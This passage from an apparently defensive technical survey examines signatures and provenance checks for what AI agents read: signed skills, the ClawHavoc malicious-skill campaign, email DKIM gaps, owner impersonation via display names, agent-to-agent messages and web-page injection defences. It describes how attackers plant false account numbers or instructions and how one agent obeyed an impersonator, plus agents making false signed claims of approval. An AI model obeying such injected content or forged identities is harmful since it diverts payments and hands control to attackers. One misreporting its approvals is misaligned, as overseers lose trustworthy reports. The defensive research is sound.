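None of these experiments gave a general agent pages signed by outside authors and measured both how many tasks it completed and how many attacks succeeded. The sign-c test used AgentDojo, but its signatures covered the model's answers, not the documents the model read. If an attacker wrote a false account number into one of AgentDojo's bills, the model could copy it into a payment, and sign-c would accept that payment as the model's own. The signatures in the MemLineage experiment covered an agent's notes, and those in the evaluation of authenticated prompts covered its instructions.

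AgentDojo would be a reasonable place to test signature checks. According to AutoDojo, most AgentDojo tasks require the agent to find a value in outside content. An experimenter could sign some of those documents with their supposed authors' keys and leave others unsigned. The attacker would then change signed documents, remove their signatures, or restore old versions. To be realistic, the test would also need some honest documents with expired signatures, reformatted text or unlisted keys.

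The most useful result would probably be the number of tasks the agent completes. A correct verifier will always reject an altered bill, but only an experiment can show how often the agent would have to refuse a genuine one.

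## Signed files and agent skills in use, and reported attacks

Some publishers already sign *agent skills*. A skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file, which tells the agent how to do a job. It may also contain scripts and reference documents. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) explains that the agent reads the instructions in SKILL.md into the text it works from and may then run the scripts with its own privileges. A malicious skill can do harm through its code or its instructions.

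Suppose Northgate publishes a skill that shows customers' agents how to find and pay its invoices, and the skill's SKILL.md file gives Northgate's account number, 4471-0093. Anyone who can change that file can redirect every payment an agent makes with it.

Signing came late to agent skills. In March 2026, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* still listed a signing protocol for skill registries as future work. Chainguard, which sells reviewed versions of skills, says the community registries had no way to verify a skill's integrity.

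### How NVIDIA signs a skill

NVIDIA uses OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation. The foundation designed it for machine-learning models, which consist of many files that belong together. As OpenSSF describes it, the signer lists every file with its hash and signs the whole list:

*L* = {(name₁, H(file₁)), …, (nameₙ, H(fileₙ))}

σ = Sign(*sk*, *L*)

NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* applies this to a skill folder as follows:

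1. NVIDIA scans the complete folder with its own scanner, SkillSpector, resolves or accepts the findings, and fills in a card that describes the skill.
2. It signs the exact folder it is going to publish. The signature goes into a separate file, skill.oms.sig, at the top level of the folder, so signing doesn't change any other file.
3. The user downloads the folder and NVIDIA's root certificate, and installs a program that can check OMS signatures.
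4. The program checks that the signer's certificate leads back to the root certificate and that the signature matches the list. It then hashes the installed files and compares them with the list.

By default, the signature covers everything in the folder except skill.oms.sig itself, so the check fails if an attacker changes the account number in Northgate's SKILL.md.

An added file has no entry in the list, so the check fails in strict mode, but the --ignore-unsigned-files option lets the folder pass. NVIDIA recommends strict mode for production unless there is a documented reason to allow additions. The option is risky for agents because they read text as well as run programs. If the signed SKILL.md tells the agent to read everything in the references folder, an attacker can add a document there with a different account number. With the option on, the check still passes because every signed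 file is intact.

NVIDIA advises users to check the final installed folder, and again after any local change. As with web pages, an attacker could still alter a file between the check and its use.

The whole procedure depends on the root certificate, which users following NVIDIA's instructions download from the company's "skills" repository on GitHub. If a user takes a skill and the certificate from that repository on the same day, an intruder who controls the repository can replace both, just as an intruder at northgate.example could replace an invoice and the key beside it. The user could detect the substitution by using a copy of the certificate saved earlier or obtained some other way.

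Other publishers can choose a different anchor. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists self-signed certificates, certificate authorities and Sigstore logins as options. IBM uses a login for its models, so the user checks that granite.preview@ibm.com made the signature. IBM still calls the feature experimental.

OpenSSF's description of the format includes no web address, expiry date or version number, so an old NVIDIA skill with a known flaw would pass the check unless the user's software also tracks versions. The signature also doesn't show where a copy came from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) makes this point about Sigstore, where a file uploaded to two registries has the same signature in both.

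### The attack on ClawHub

ClawHub is the main skill marketplace for OpenClaw, the open-source agent in the sleeper-channel example. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) reports an audit of all 2,857 skills then on the site. Koi, a security company, judged 341 of them malicious and attributed 335 of those to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

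Most of these skills contained no malware. They offered something ordinary, such as a summary of YouTube videos or a cryptocurrency tracker, but SKILL.md had a "Prerequisites" section that required the user to install a helper program first. On Windows, this was a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners couldn't open. On a Mac, the user had to paste a command that fetched Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords, wallet files and login keys. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes one such skill, "Yahoo Finance", which no antivirus engine flagged because only its setup instructions were harmful.

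Some accounts leave it unclear whether the attackers uploaded these skills as malware or tampered with genuine ones. SC Media's *Massive OpenClaw supply chain attack floods OpenClaw with malicious skills* says the marketplace was "compromised". Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, writes that one publisher "injected" malicious payloads into most of its catalogue. The difference matters because a signature would expose tampering with another publisher's skill, but it would not expose malware that a publisher had signed itself.

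The first-hand evidence strongly suggests that the attackers uploaded their own malicious skills rather than taking over genuine ones. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* states that they registered as ClawHub developers, then created the skills and uploaded them in bulk. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) traces the skills to a handful of accounts and gives publication dates for the earliest ones. Three of those were malicious in version 1.0.0. One account, hightower6eu, published 28 copies of the same "auto-updater" under names with random endings, such as auto-updater-161ks.

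Unit 42's wording fits this account, since the publisher that added the payloads owned the catalogue. Even if some of its skills were harmless at first, the same publisher would have held the key and could have signed the new versions. The reports don't give a full version history for each of the 341 skills, so a few exceptions are possible, but none of the first-hand reports describes an attacker changing another developer's skill.

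*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, notes that the attackers copied popular skills under nearly identical names. Koi found 29 misspellings of the name of ClawHub's own tool, such as "clawhubb". A signature by the publisher of "clawhubb" would be valid, so the user's software can detect the imitation only if it already knows which key belongs to the publisher of "clawhub".

The published totals differ partly because the researchers counted at different times and in different ways:

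| Report | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February 2026 | 341 | Skills on ClawHub at the time of the audit |
| OpenSourceMalware, 3 February | 386 | Skills from seven accounts, a few of which it marks as not malicious |
| Antiy CERT, 5 February | 1,184 | All malicious packages in ClawHub's history, from 12 accounts |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 | Skills found as the site grew to more than 10,700 |

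The number of people who lost data is unknown. Antiy CERT counted 14,285 downloads of 60 malicious skills from one account, but a download doesn't show that anyone followed the instructions, and publishers can inflate download counts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) says the attackers inflated theirs to push their skills up the rankings.

### What signatures could have changed

Publishing on ClawHub required only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* adds that no marketplace required a verified identity to publish, so nobody could tell the 12 accounts from honest newcomers in advance. If ClawHub had required signatures but still not verified identities, hightower6eu could have created a key and signed all 677 packages that Antiy CERT attributes to the account.

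Koi found that the Mac malware had an *ad hoc* signature, which macOS accepts as a record of the file's contents but which does not name a developer. In a variant that OpenSourceMalware examined, the installation commands that the user was persuaded to run also removed the mark that macOS puts on downloaded files, which let the program bypass the system's usual check.

Signatures also can't detect changes outside the signed folder. Unit 42 explains that many skills sent Mac users to a text-sharing site for a command, which the attacker could replace at any time without changing the published skill. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* describes a later version of this attack that used a polished site posing as OpenClaw's official download page. A publisher can close this gap by putting the hash of each download in the signed folder, though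 a dishonest publisher has no reason to do so.

A skill called money-radar, which Unit 42 found still available in May 2026, comes closest to value substitution. It was presented as a financial adviser. Each time the agent used it, SKILL.md required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's site and recommend them through the links given there, which earned the publisher commission. The publisher could change those links after the user had installed the skill. A signature on the skill's folder would have stayed valid after such a change, because the links were not in the folder.

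Some registries list skills but leave the files in their authors' GitHub repositories. If an author gives up a username, someone else may be able to register it and publish a different skill at the old address. *Context Matters* (2026) found 121 skills on Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory that pointed to seven repositories open to this takeover. The researchers reserved the account names to keep attackers out. ClawHub distributes the files itself, which lowers the risk.

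A signature would help here, since the new owner of the username wouldn't have the old author's private key. This works only if the user's software already has the matching public key and doesn't accept whoever now controls the username.

### Signed malware in ordinary software

In the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, malicious code got a valid signature in a different way. The attackers broke into the company and put a program on the server that built its product Orion. While the server compiled Orion, the program swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor. SolarWinds then signed the finished software with its own certificate and sent it to customers as a normal update.

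The signature didn't expose the replacement of genuine code because the attackers made the swap before the publisher signed the update. Even an honest publisher can end up signing malware this way. If the attackers had changed the update on a download server after signing, the signature check would have failed on every customer's machine. The same attack could work on Northgate's skill if an intruder edited the folder before Northgate signed it.

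*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists SolarWinds among the incidents that led security guides to recommend tamper-resistant build systems and signed records of how software was made. One format for such records, in-toto, lets a verifier check that the expected steps produced the file a user receives, according to *Agentic process evidence* (2026). This adds protection earlier in the process, but if a build server signs the record, an intruder who controls that server may be able to falsify the record as well as the file.

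### Is a signed skill trustworthy?

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* argues that a skill is untrusted code until somebody has verified its behaviour, whoever signed it. A signature shows that a signer endorsed the folder at some point, but not that the skill takes only the actions its *manifest* lists as permitted. Without evidence of that, the agent's software should ask the user before every action it can't undo, such as a payment or an email. Such frequent requests would cause approval fatigue, so the operator should verify the skill separately before the agent starts, which lets the software ask less often.

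The proposal has four levels of verification:

| Level | What it rests on | When the software asks the user |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | Before every irreversible action |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches for its list of actions | Before irreversible actions outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed tests with simulated attackers | As for "declared", but the software stops the session if actions and records disagree |
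| Formal | A program has checked a proof of the skill's behaviour | As for "tested" |

The operator sets the level before the agent reads any outside input, and the agent can't raise it or edit the skill during the session. The formal level is still only a goal.

A skill passes the tests only if every effect it has on the outside world matches an action that the software approved and logged, and every action logged as carried out matches a real effect. If the log shows one approved email and the skill sent two, the skill fails. This would catch hidden actions but not a wrong account number, because a payment of €1,840 to account 9920-5518 can be approved, logged and carried out as recorded. The proposed list of permissions also describes a payment only by currency and amount, though a developer could add a payee.

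The ClawHub skills are a fairly good test of the argument. To run a hidden command, a skill would have to declare it or get the user's approval. But in many ClawHavoc skills, SKILL.md contained instructions for people to paste the command into their own terminal, where the agent's software can't intervene. And money-radar could have passed a test and then fetched new links the next day.

The paper outlines how to run the tests but reports no results. Its author, Alfredo Metere, works for Enclawed, and the design draws on software of the same name. The paper's central claim doesn't depend on the tests or on Enclawed, and NVIDIA agrees with it: "Signing does not prove a skill is safe."

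Yet the "declared" level still relies on a signature, because it rests entirely on the reputation of a signer who says they have examined the skill. The objection is therefore to reading too much into a signature. A signer may be stating that they published the skill or that they checked what it does, and a verifier needs to know which.

The case for signatures is that they make wrongdoing traceable. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) considers an insider who publishes a malicious skill with a signed list of permissions. The skill needs those permissions to do damage, so the insider has to sign for them. That signature gives investigators much better evidence than an unexplained script in the system would. An outside attacker would mostly have to steal a signing key.

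The other benefit of signing is revocation. ClawHub could already delete hightower6eu's account, but copies of the skills stayed in a public GitHub archive, where an automated account had made every entry. If the skills had been signed, software that encountered one of these copies could have identified the publisher and refused all 677 packages after a single revocation. Revocation wouldn't recover stolen passwords, and it does little against attackers who can get a new account for free. Unit 42 found the same setup trick in skills that another account published on 17 May 2026, with a new server and a different stealer.

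So revocation works best when identities are hard to replace, as a registered company's would be. Even then, the signature identifies the owner of the key, who may be a victim, as in the SolarWinds attack, where it identified the company the attackers had broken into.

Agents still need to verify who wrote a skill even when a registry scans it. ClawHub added automatic scans after the February reports, but Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. One had 22 MB of padding after its payload, which made the file too large for many scanners. Scanners can also disagree, as the title of *ClawHub Security Signals: When VirusTotal, Static Analysis, and SkillSpector Disagree* (2026) indicates.

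### A valid signature without permission to act

*WebAgents* keeps the questions about a package apart. Its signed file, agent.pkg, contains a workflow, instructions and a list of what the workflow needs, but no scripts or other programs. The user's software asks in turn:

1. Is the package intact, and does the signature match?
2. Has the user's system accepted this signer's key for this kind of package?
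3. Which of the requested tools, data and spending limits does the user allow?

The answers go into a *Run Plan*, which includes hashes of the package and the approved settings. Just before the workflow starts, the software checks everything again and blocks the run if anything has changed.

One test package, from a fictional airline called WebAir, can search for flights, quote fares and make simulated purchases. In one set-up, the user's system accepted the airline's signature and let the package read a travel profile, but blocked it from reading identity documents, paying or making purchases. The airline's signature can't override that decision. The customer could likewise let Northgate's payment skill read invoices but require the verifier to check every payment.

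In a test with simulated services, the system blocked all 716 attempts to break its rules and accepted all 295 harmless controls. The researchers also switched off one check at a time. Without the check on accepted signers, the system stopped only 2 of a small sample of 14 attacks that used an untrusted key or a key accepted for another purpose, even though its signature check still worked.

The same team wrote the attacks and the defences, and says the percentages describe only this set of cases. The tests didn't cover reverting to an older release. The checks took 59 to 489 milliseconds per package, and the signature accounted for less than half a millisecond of that.

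None of these checks stops an approved payment tool from using a false account number in an invoice.

### Commercial prompt signing

Companies can also sign the instructions they give their own agents. *What is Prompt Signing?*, published by the signing-software vendor Keyfactor, describes a service for this. An employee writes an instruction, such as a system prompt or a task description. A central service checks that the employee is allowed to issue it, then signs it with a key held in protected hardware and adds a trusted timestamp. Before the agent starts, a verifier checks the signature, traces the certificate to the company's own certificate authority, and rejects the instruction if it is too old. Long-running agents repeat the check whenever they receive new instructions.

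The age limit is meant to prevent replay. In Keyfactor's example, an attacker captures a signed order to transfer 1,728 dollars and submits it again days later. A five-minute limit would stop that, but not a resubmission after two minutes. Payment instructions also need a single-use number, like the one in Maloyan and Namiot's approvals.

Keyfactor says that the signature doesn't prove an instruction is safe and doesn't cover documents or tool results that the agent reads after launch. If a manager signs "Pay Northgate's invoice 2041", nobody can change that sentence undetected, but the account number is in the invoice, which that signature doesn't protect. Prompt signing checks only the initial prompt, whereas the signed workflows of Weng and colleagues at least compare each later tool call with a template.

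Keyfactor's reason for leaving documents out is less convincing for invoices than for most content. Keyfactor recommends signing an input if someone writes it in a separate step, it has an identifiable authorised issuer, and a false version could do serious harm. Northgate's invoice arguably meets all three conditions. In practice, a company can require its own staff to sign with certificates from its own authority, but it has no such control over its suppliers. To check the invoice as well, the company would have to persuade Northgate to sign it, and then add Northgate's key to the company's trust list.

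## Relayed messages and unsigned text

Even if Northgate signs every invoice, it may announce a new bank account by email, which is harder to check than a page at a fixed URL. Nobody requested the email and its sender chose its identifier, so the verifier has no requested handle to compare with that identifier. Anyone can write to a company's address, and many who do are not on the trust list. The email also passes through *relays* (people, servers or agents that pass on content written by someone else), and some of them change it.

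An agent that starts the exchange can rule out older messages by putting a random reference number in its question to Northgate and accepting only a signed reply that contains that number. This doesn't work for news that Northgate sends unprompted, such as a change of account.

### What a DKIM signature covers

The most common email signature is DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM). *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) defines it as a way for a domain's owner to "claim some responsibility for a message". Mail providers use it mainly against spam and forged senders, and Gmail and Yahoo have required it from bulk senders since February 2024.

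When an employee of Northgate sends an email, the company's mail server adds a header like this one (with the hash and signature shortened):

```
DKIM-Signature: v=1; a=rsa-sha256; c=relaxed/relaxed;
    d=northgate.example; s=mail1; t=1788307200; x=1788912000;
    h=from:to:subject:date; bh=Xk2…9aQ=; b=Rv7…Lw==
```

The server puts the body into a standard form and hashes it. It then signs the headers listed under h, together with the DKIM header itself, which contains the body hash:

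bh = H(canon(body))

b = Sign(*sk*, canon(listed headers) ‖ canon(DKIM header with b left empty))

The receiver fetches the public key from the DNS record for mail1._domainkey.northgate.example and repeats the calculation. The optional fields t and x give the signing and expiry times, here 2 and 9 September 2026.

The sender must sign the From header and chooses which other headers to sign. A relay can change any unsigned header without breaking the signature. The optional l field limits the signature to the first part of the body, so an attacker could add a false account number after that point and the signature would still be valid. A verifier for payments should reject signatures that use this field.

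DKIM identifies a domain rather than a person, because the company's server holds the key and signs for everyone who sends mail through it. To know whether Northgate's accountant or its receptionist wrote a message, an agent has to rely on how well the server checks its own users. Crocker and colleagues also deliberately separate the signer from the supposed author, so that a newsletter service, for example, can sign a client's mail under its own domain. An attacker can therefore put northgate.example in the From line and add a valid signature by attacker.example. A companion standard called DMARC catches this by comparing the domain in the From line with the domain that passed authentication, and an agent's verifier has to do the same.

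### Mailing lists and replayed mail

The specification assumes that relays typically make no substantive change to a message. Mailing lists are the well-known exception. Adding a footer changes the body hash, and adding the list's name to the subject line changes a header that is usually signed. Either change breaks the author's signature. The list can sign the changed message with its own key, but the receiver then knows only that the list sent it. If an agent treats every broken signature as an attack, it will reject honest mail from lists, but ignoring broken signatures makes it easy for an attacker to strip signatures.

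Replay is possible because DKIM doesn't sign the delivery instructions that mail servers give each other, which are separate from the To line the reader sees. Anyone who has a signed message can therefore send it again to other people. The bookkeeper whom Northgate dismissed could resend a genuine August email that gives account 3305-7716. If the signature has no expiry date and the key is still in the DNS, the email will still verify in October. A verifier can reject old dates and message identifiers it has already seen, but only if the signature covers those headers.

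Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), an experimental IETF specification from 2019, is meant for mail that passes through mailing lists and forwarding services. Each relay records whether the message passed authentication when it arrived, and signs that record. The receiver has to trust the relay, because a dishonest one could record that a forged message had passed. The chain also doesn't show what the relay changed.

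Drafts for a successor, DKIM2, address both editing and replay. Each server signs the addresses it is sending from and to, so a copy resent to someone else no longer matches the signed addresses. A relay that edits the message records how to undo its edits, so the receiver can rebuild the earlier version and check its signature. With DKIM2, a verifier could separate Northgate's words from a mailing list's footer, but it would still learn only which domain the words came from.

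### Email that the author signs

S/MIME and OpenPGP, both from the 1990s, let a message's author sign it. With S/MIME, a certificate authority vouches that a key belongs to an email address. OpenPGP users exchange keys themselves or rely on keys that other people have signed. Northgate's accountant could sign a message with a key that nobody else at the company holds, and the trust list could include that key.

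Few people use either system outside organisations that require it, since each author has to obtain a key, protect it and move it to every new device. An agent that accepted only mail signed with one of them would reject nearly everything it received. Both kinds of signature usually cover the body of a message but not its subject or recipients, so someone who receives a signed message can send it on as if its author had written to a different person. A dishonest recipient could reuse "Please pay this today" in this way unless the signed text identifies the invoice and the customer.

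### A colleague forwards new bank details

Suppose the customer is a company called Brightwater. Dana, who works in its purchasing department, forwards an email to the payments agent with the words "Please use these details from now on." An attacker wrote the forwarded email, which appears to come from accounts@northgate.example and gives a new account, 9920-5518.

Brightwater's mail server signs Dana's email. The signature is valid, the signing domain matches the From line, and nobody has altered the message on its way to the agent. It supports some statements about the email and not others:

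| Statement | Does the signature support it? |
|---|---|
| Brightwater's server sent this email | Yes |
| Dana sent it | Only if the server checks its users and nobody else has access to her account |
| The forwarded text is exactly what Dana received | No, since she or her mail program could have changed it |
| Northgate wrote the forwarded text | No |
| 9920-5518 is Northgate's account | No |

If Dana signed with her own S/MIME key, the second row would no longer depend on the server, but the last three rows would stay the same. *Signed but Not Safe* reports the same weakness in experiments where a false line entered a request before an agent signed its requirements.

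Forwarding also removes evidence, because a mail program usually copies the text of the old message into the new one but leaves out most of its headers, including any DKIM signature. If Dana attached the original message as a file instead, the verifier could check it separately and would find that northgate.example had not signed it. But if an intruder had sent the message from a real Northgate mailbox, its signature would be valid. This is one reason for the narrow trust list described earlier, which accepts an account number for Northgate only if it is signed with Northgate's finance key.

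Code can't reliably find where forwarded text begins, because mail programs mark it in different ways and people edit it. The verifier therefore can't reliably label Dana's own words with her name and the forwarded text as unsigned. It is safer to limit what the agent may use Dana's emails for. The agent could accept her approval of an invoice for goods she ordered, for example, but never take a payee's account number from her email.

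Brightwater may still want to let Dana update a supplier's details after checking them. A form with one field for the new account and another for how she confirmed it would work better than email. By signing the form, she would be signing a statement that she had checked the number, which a forwarded message doesn't contain.

### Quotations, summaries and screenshots

A chat platform records which account posted a message but doesn't check whether a quotation in it is genuine. Dana could make up a sentence and attribute it to the finance director, or pass on one that someone else made up. A link to the director's message is better evidence, because the agent can fetch the original from the platform and see which account posted it.

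A signature on a text doesn't cover a summary of it, because the words are different. The agent that wrote the summary can sign it, but as with an agent's signed notes, that signature doesn't support an account number in it. The agent should send Northgate's signed invoice with the summary so the recipient's verifier can extract the account number from the original.

Sharing a screenshot or other image can strip its signature. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) measured this for a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls on a separate machine. The gateway issues an image as a receipt for each user message it accepts, and people may paste the receipt into a ticket or send it through a chat program that compresses it. The table shows how often each kind of proof could still be verified, with 25 trials of each.

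| Proof | Unchanged file | JPEG, quality 90 | JPEG, quality 30 | Half size | Screenshot | 10% cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate digital signature | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Keyed watermark | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| QR code with HMAC tag | 92% | 92% | 92% | 100% | 96% | 96% |

Even light compression changes the file's bytes, so the ordinary signature failed every time. The watermark is spread across the picture, and the detector could not find it after cropping or a screenshot. A QR code has corner patterns that help software find it and enough redundancy to restore up to about 30% of its data. Across all eight conditions, the QR code verified 94% of the time on average, and the verifier accepted none of 25 codes made with the wrong key. The QR code failed in two of the 25 trials with an unchanged file, so an agent using it would have to reject some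 genuine receipts.

Even if the code survives, it doesn't authenticate the picture around it. Someone could place a genuine code next to a false account number, and the code would still verify. The tag covers a user identifier, a message identifier and a hash of the message, but the code doesn't contain the message, so the verifier would need the original to compare with the hash. For an invoice, Northgate could put the amount and account number inside the code along with a digital signature, and the agent could read those values from the code instead of the picture.

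### Display names and metadata envelopes

An agent can also mistake who is writing to it directly. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) recounts a case from a two-week test in which Natalie Shapira and colleagues attacked agents running on OpenClaw. An outsider changed their display name to that of an agent's owner and wrote to the agent in a new channel. The agent took the outsider for its owner and obeyed, giving the outsider full control.

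Maiti's remedy, designed for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, wraps each incoming message in a *metadata envelope*. The agent's software, not the sender, fills in the sender's identity, the channel and the time. The model is instructed to trust only this envelope for the sender's identity. The software marks display names, quoted and forwarded messages, chat history and tool results as untrusted. Under these rules, Dana's identity would come from the envelope, and the supplier's message below her note would be marked as untrusted.

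This is the right division, but the model has to follow it. Maiti calls the envelope "cryptographically structured" but doesn't specify a signature or key for it. Maiti also describes this layer as the most brittle of the four in the design, because it is the only one that depends on the model following instructions. An attacker could exploit this with fake records like those of Choi and colleagues. Maiti reports that the labels made the agents less likely to follow injected instructions but gives no figures.

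Ordinary code can check the sender's identity instead. In aiAuthZ, the user's software computes an HMAC over the user, the session, a hash of the message, a single-use number and the time. The gateway checks the HMAC and accepts a tool call only if it refers to the latest verified message. The sender's display name doesn't affect the check. Kodathala tested the rules on nine attack scenarios reconstructed from the same study. The complete gateway blocked all nine. A version that checked only the arguments of each call blocked four and missed the five impersonation cases, because the attacker asked for something the owner was allowed to do.

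Kodathala wrote both versions, so this tests the identity check rather than comparing it with other products. The check also doesn't help when the real user asks the agent to deal with an attacker's text. If a Brightwater employee tells the agent to act on Dana's email, the request comes from an authorised person even though the email contains a false account number, so only a rule about the payee can stop the payment.

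### Messages between agents

Agents from different companies increasingly exchange messages. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for this in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation took it over that June. An agent publishes a file called an *agent card* at a fixed location on its website. The card gives the agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements. *A2ABreak* (2026) points out that the agent's operator writes the card and that the rest of the exchange relies on it, yet signing it is optional. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* specifies the format of the card's signature.

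A signed card helps a customer's agent find the real Northgate agent, but it doesn't cover the messages that follow. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025), which predates A2A version 1.0, found that the protocol's streaming channels did not require a signature or a single-use number on each message. Someone between two agents could change payment details without the protocol raising an alert. HTTPS prevents this except at a relay that decrypts the messages. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) notes that even an authentic card can contain false or dangerous statements about what the agent does.

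Qiu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Transfer Protocol*, adapt DKIM's approach to agents. Each agent has an address like billing@northgate.example. Its domain's server checks which agent is sending, signs the whole message, including the addresses of the sender and recipient, and publishes its public key in the DNS. The receiving server checks the signature and stores the message until the recipient comes online. This closes several of DKIM's gaps:

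| | DKIM | Agent Transfer Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Signed parts | Chosen headers and usually the whole body | Everything except the signature |
| Signing domain | May differ from the sender's | Must match the sender's |
| Same message sent to someone else | Signature stays valid | Signed recipient no longer matches |
| Old message | Expiry date optional | Receiving server enforces an age limit |

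In tests of a prototype, the receiving server rejected eight kinds of bad message, including altered content, replays, and a valid signature by the wrong domain. A separate program could still verify stored messages later with the original key, which didn't change during the tests. Passing through both domains' servers added about 2.7 milliseconds, measured on a single machine. When the receiving server was unreachable for 270 seconds, three or four of the messages sent in each run passed the age limit before the server could deliver them.

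Qiu and colleagues say that A2A could offer similar protection with HTTP Message Signatures, stored messages and a rule tying the key to the sender's domain. They also note that a domain's signature does not prove who the author is or that they had permission to act. If Dana's agent passes on the attacker's bank details, the message will still carry a valid signature from brightwater.example.

### When an agent reports its own results

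An agent with its own key can also sign a false statement. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks another to refund $120 and adds that Alice approved it. Every signature on the connection, the agent card and the request might be genuine, but they identify only the sender, and the recipient needs to check whether the sender is telling the truth.

Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), requires an agent to support its claims with evidence it did not write. A separate service holds the signing keys and keeps a log of the agent's actions that the agent can't edit. When another program runs a tool for the agent, that program reports the result to the log. The agent attaches the relevant log entries to its message, and the recipient marks each claim as *proven*, *unproven* or *failed*. A claim that rests only on the agent's own report can't be marked *proven*.

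An agent could cite a real log entry that doesn't support its claim. It chooses the names of its own tool calls, so it could name a harmless request to read a file "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it, and present her approval as permission for a refund. PCM therefore links the records of the approval, the question Alice answered and the action she was asked about. The message can also require that the approval cover the current request, since Alice might have approved a $5 refund when the agent is asking for $50.

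Of 926 test messages, 712 contained lies, and PCM accepted 10 of these. In all 10, the agent cited a pass from an earlier run of software tests, although the code had since changed and the tests had then failed. The recipient would have accepted all 712 lies under plain A2A, and between 504 and 712 under Ghosh's models of six existing protocols. Ghosh wrote the lies, the protocol and the models, and most of the other protocols don't try to check such claims. The comparison is good evidence that a sender's signature doesn't address this problem, but it doesn't measure how often agents lie.

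PCM would help Brightwater only partly. It can prove that an agent connected to northgate.example or that a named person approved a payment. None of its four types of claim covers who wrote an account number, so an accurate log could record that the agent read 9920-5518 from a forged page. The recipient would still need Northgate's own signature on the number.

### Comments and advertisements on trusted pages

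Unsigned text also reaches agents through pages they have good reason to trust. A browser on its own treats anything a script adds to the main page as the site's own content, even if the script came from an advertiser. *What It Is, Not What It Says* measured this problem and presents INTACT, a system that records which company's script created or changed each element of a page, such as a link, button or paragraph.

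On 1,270 home pages captured in September 2026, the browser's method attributed an average of 10.0% of elements to outside companies, while INTACT attributed 22.7%. The browser missed 58.7% of the outside elements, including at least one on 86% of the pages. Many of the missed elements could do more than display text, and the browser missed 92.2% of the outside elements that submit forms. An agent that trusts everything from northgate.example would therefore often trust advertisers and other outside companies too.

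INTACT uses these records to limit what an agent can do. The model receives one element at a time, so text in an advertisement can't make it click a button elsewhere on the page. Ordinary code then checks that the element allows the proposed action, and asks the user before acting on an outside company's element. In a test on 1,091 pages, with a model told to obey injected instructions, 73.1% of attacks influenced the plan of an agent given the whole page. With INTACT, 12.8% got past the planner, and those would have led at most to a question for the user. Without an attack, INTACT would not have asked the user anything on 979 of the same 1,091 tasks.

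The main drawback was that planning took a median of 83 seconds instead of 2.5. Working one element at a time also lost necessary functions in 3.7% of tasks, as judged by a language model. These results cover planning only, because the researchers did not carry out the plans.

INTACT trusts everything that the site delivers. This presumably includes customers' comments if Northgate's server stores them and sends them as part of the page. A commenter could write that payments now go to account 9920-5518, and INTACT would treat the comment as Northgate's text. A signature over the whole page would have the same weakness. Signing only the payment section, as HTMLTrust allows, avoids this problem if the verifier takes payment details only from that section.

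### Hiding text the agent can't verify

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that separates a site's own text from its users' text. The system replaces comments, reviews and advertisements with labelled placeholders before the agent sees the page. If the agent needs something from a hidden part, it asks a quarantined model like the one in the split design. That model may return only a value of a fixed type. If the answer is free text, the user has to approve it.

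In 100 tasks on ten purpose-built websites, agents did about as well with the masks as without them, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. In a separate test, none of the injected instructions succeeded. But Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong value of the right type can still get through. For example, a wrong account number can get through if it contains only digits, but an international one, which also contains letters, would need the user's approval.

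The system also depends on labels showing which parts to hide. Site owners can write these, and 15 to 30 rules were enough for each of three large sites. A language model that saw the pages' structure but not their text could write them too, though it missed 5.8% of the groups of untrusted elements on Booking, 8.5% on GitLab and none on Reddit. According to *What It Is, Not What It Says*, a single wrong label raised the success rate of attacks from 0% to 6%.

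A signature check could supply some of these labels. The verifier can identify exactly which parts of a page an accepted author has signed, so it could hide the rest without inferring from the page's structure what to hide. Nobody appears to have tested this combination, and on today's web it would hide almost everything.

### Choosing a fallback

When a value has no acceptable signature, the agent's software has several options, each of which can fail in its own way:

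| Fallback | What the agent can still do | How a false account number could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the unsigned text | Use the rest of the page and ask limited questions about the hidden part | The answer has the right type but the wrong value |
| Ask the user | Make any payment the user approves | The user approves a number they can't judge |
| Confirm through a second channel | Pay once the supplier has confirmed the number | The attacker supplied the phone number or controls the other channel |
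| Read without writing | Summarise, compare and prepare a draft | A person copies the number from the draft without checking it |

Hiding unverified text from the agent works for tasks that don't need that text, such as downloading an invoice from a page that also has a forum. It doesn't help with a change of bank details, because the agent needs the text it can't verify.

Asking the user doesn't help much either, because nobody at Brightwater would recognise Northgate's new account number, even if a window showed the exact value, as in PerMIT.

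For new bank details, the best fallback is usually to contact the supplier another way. Dana or a colleague could phone Northgate on the number in the original contract and ask someone to read out the account number. The phone number must not come from the email, and a reply to the email doesn't count as a second channel because the attacker may control the mailbox.

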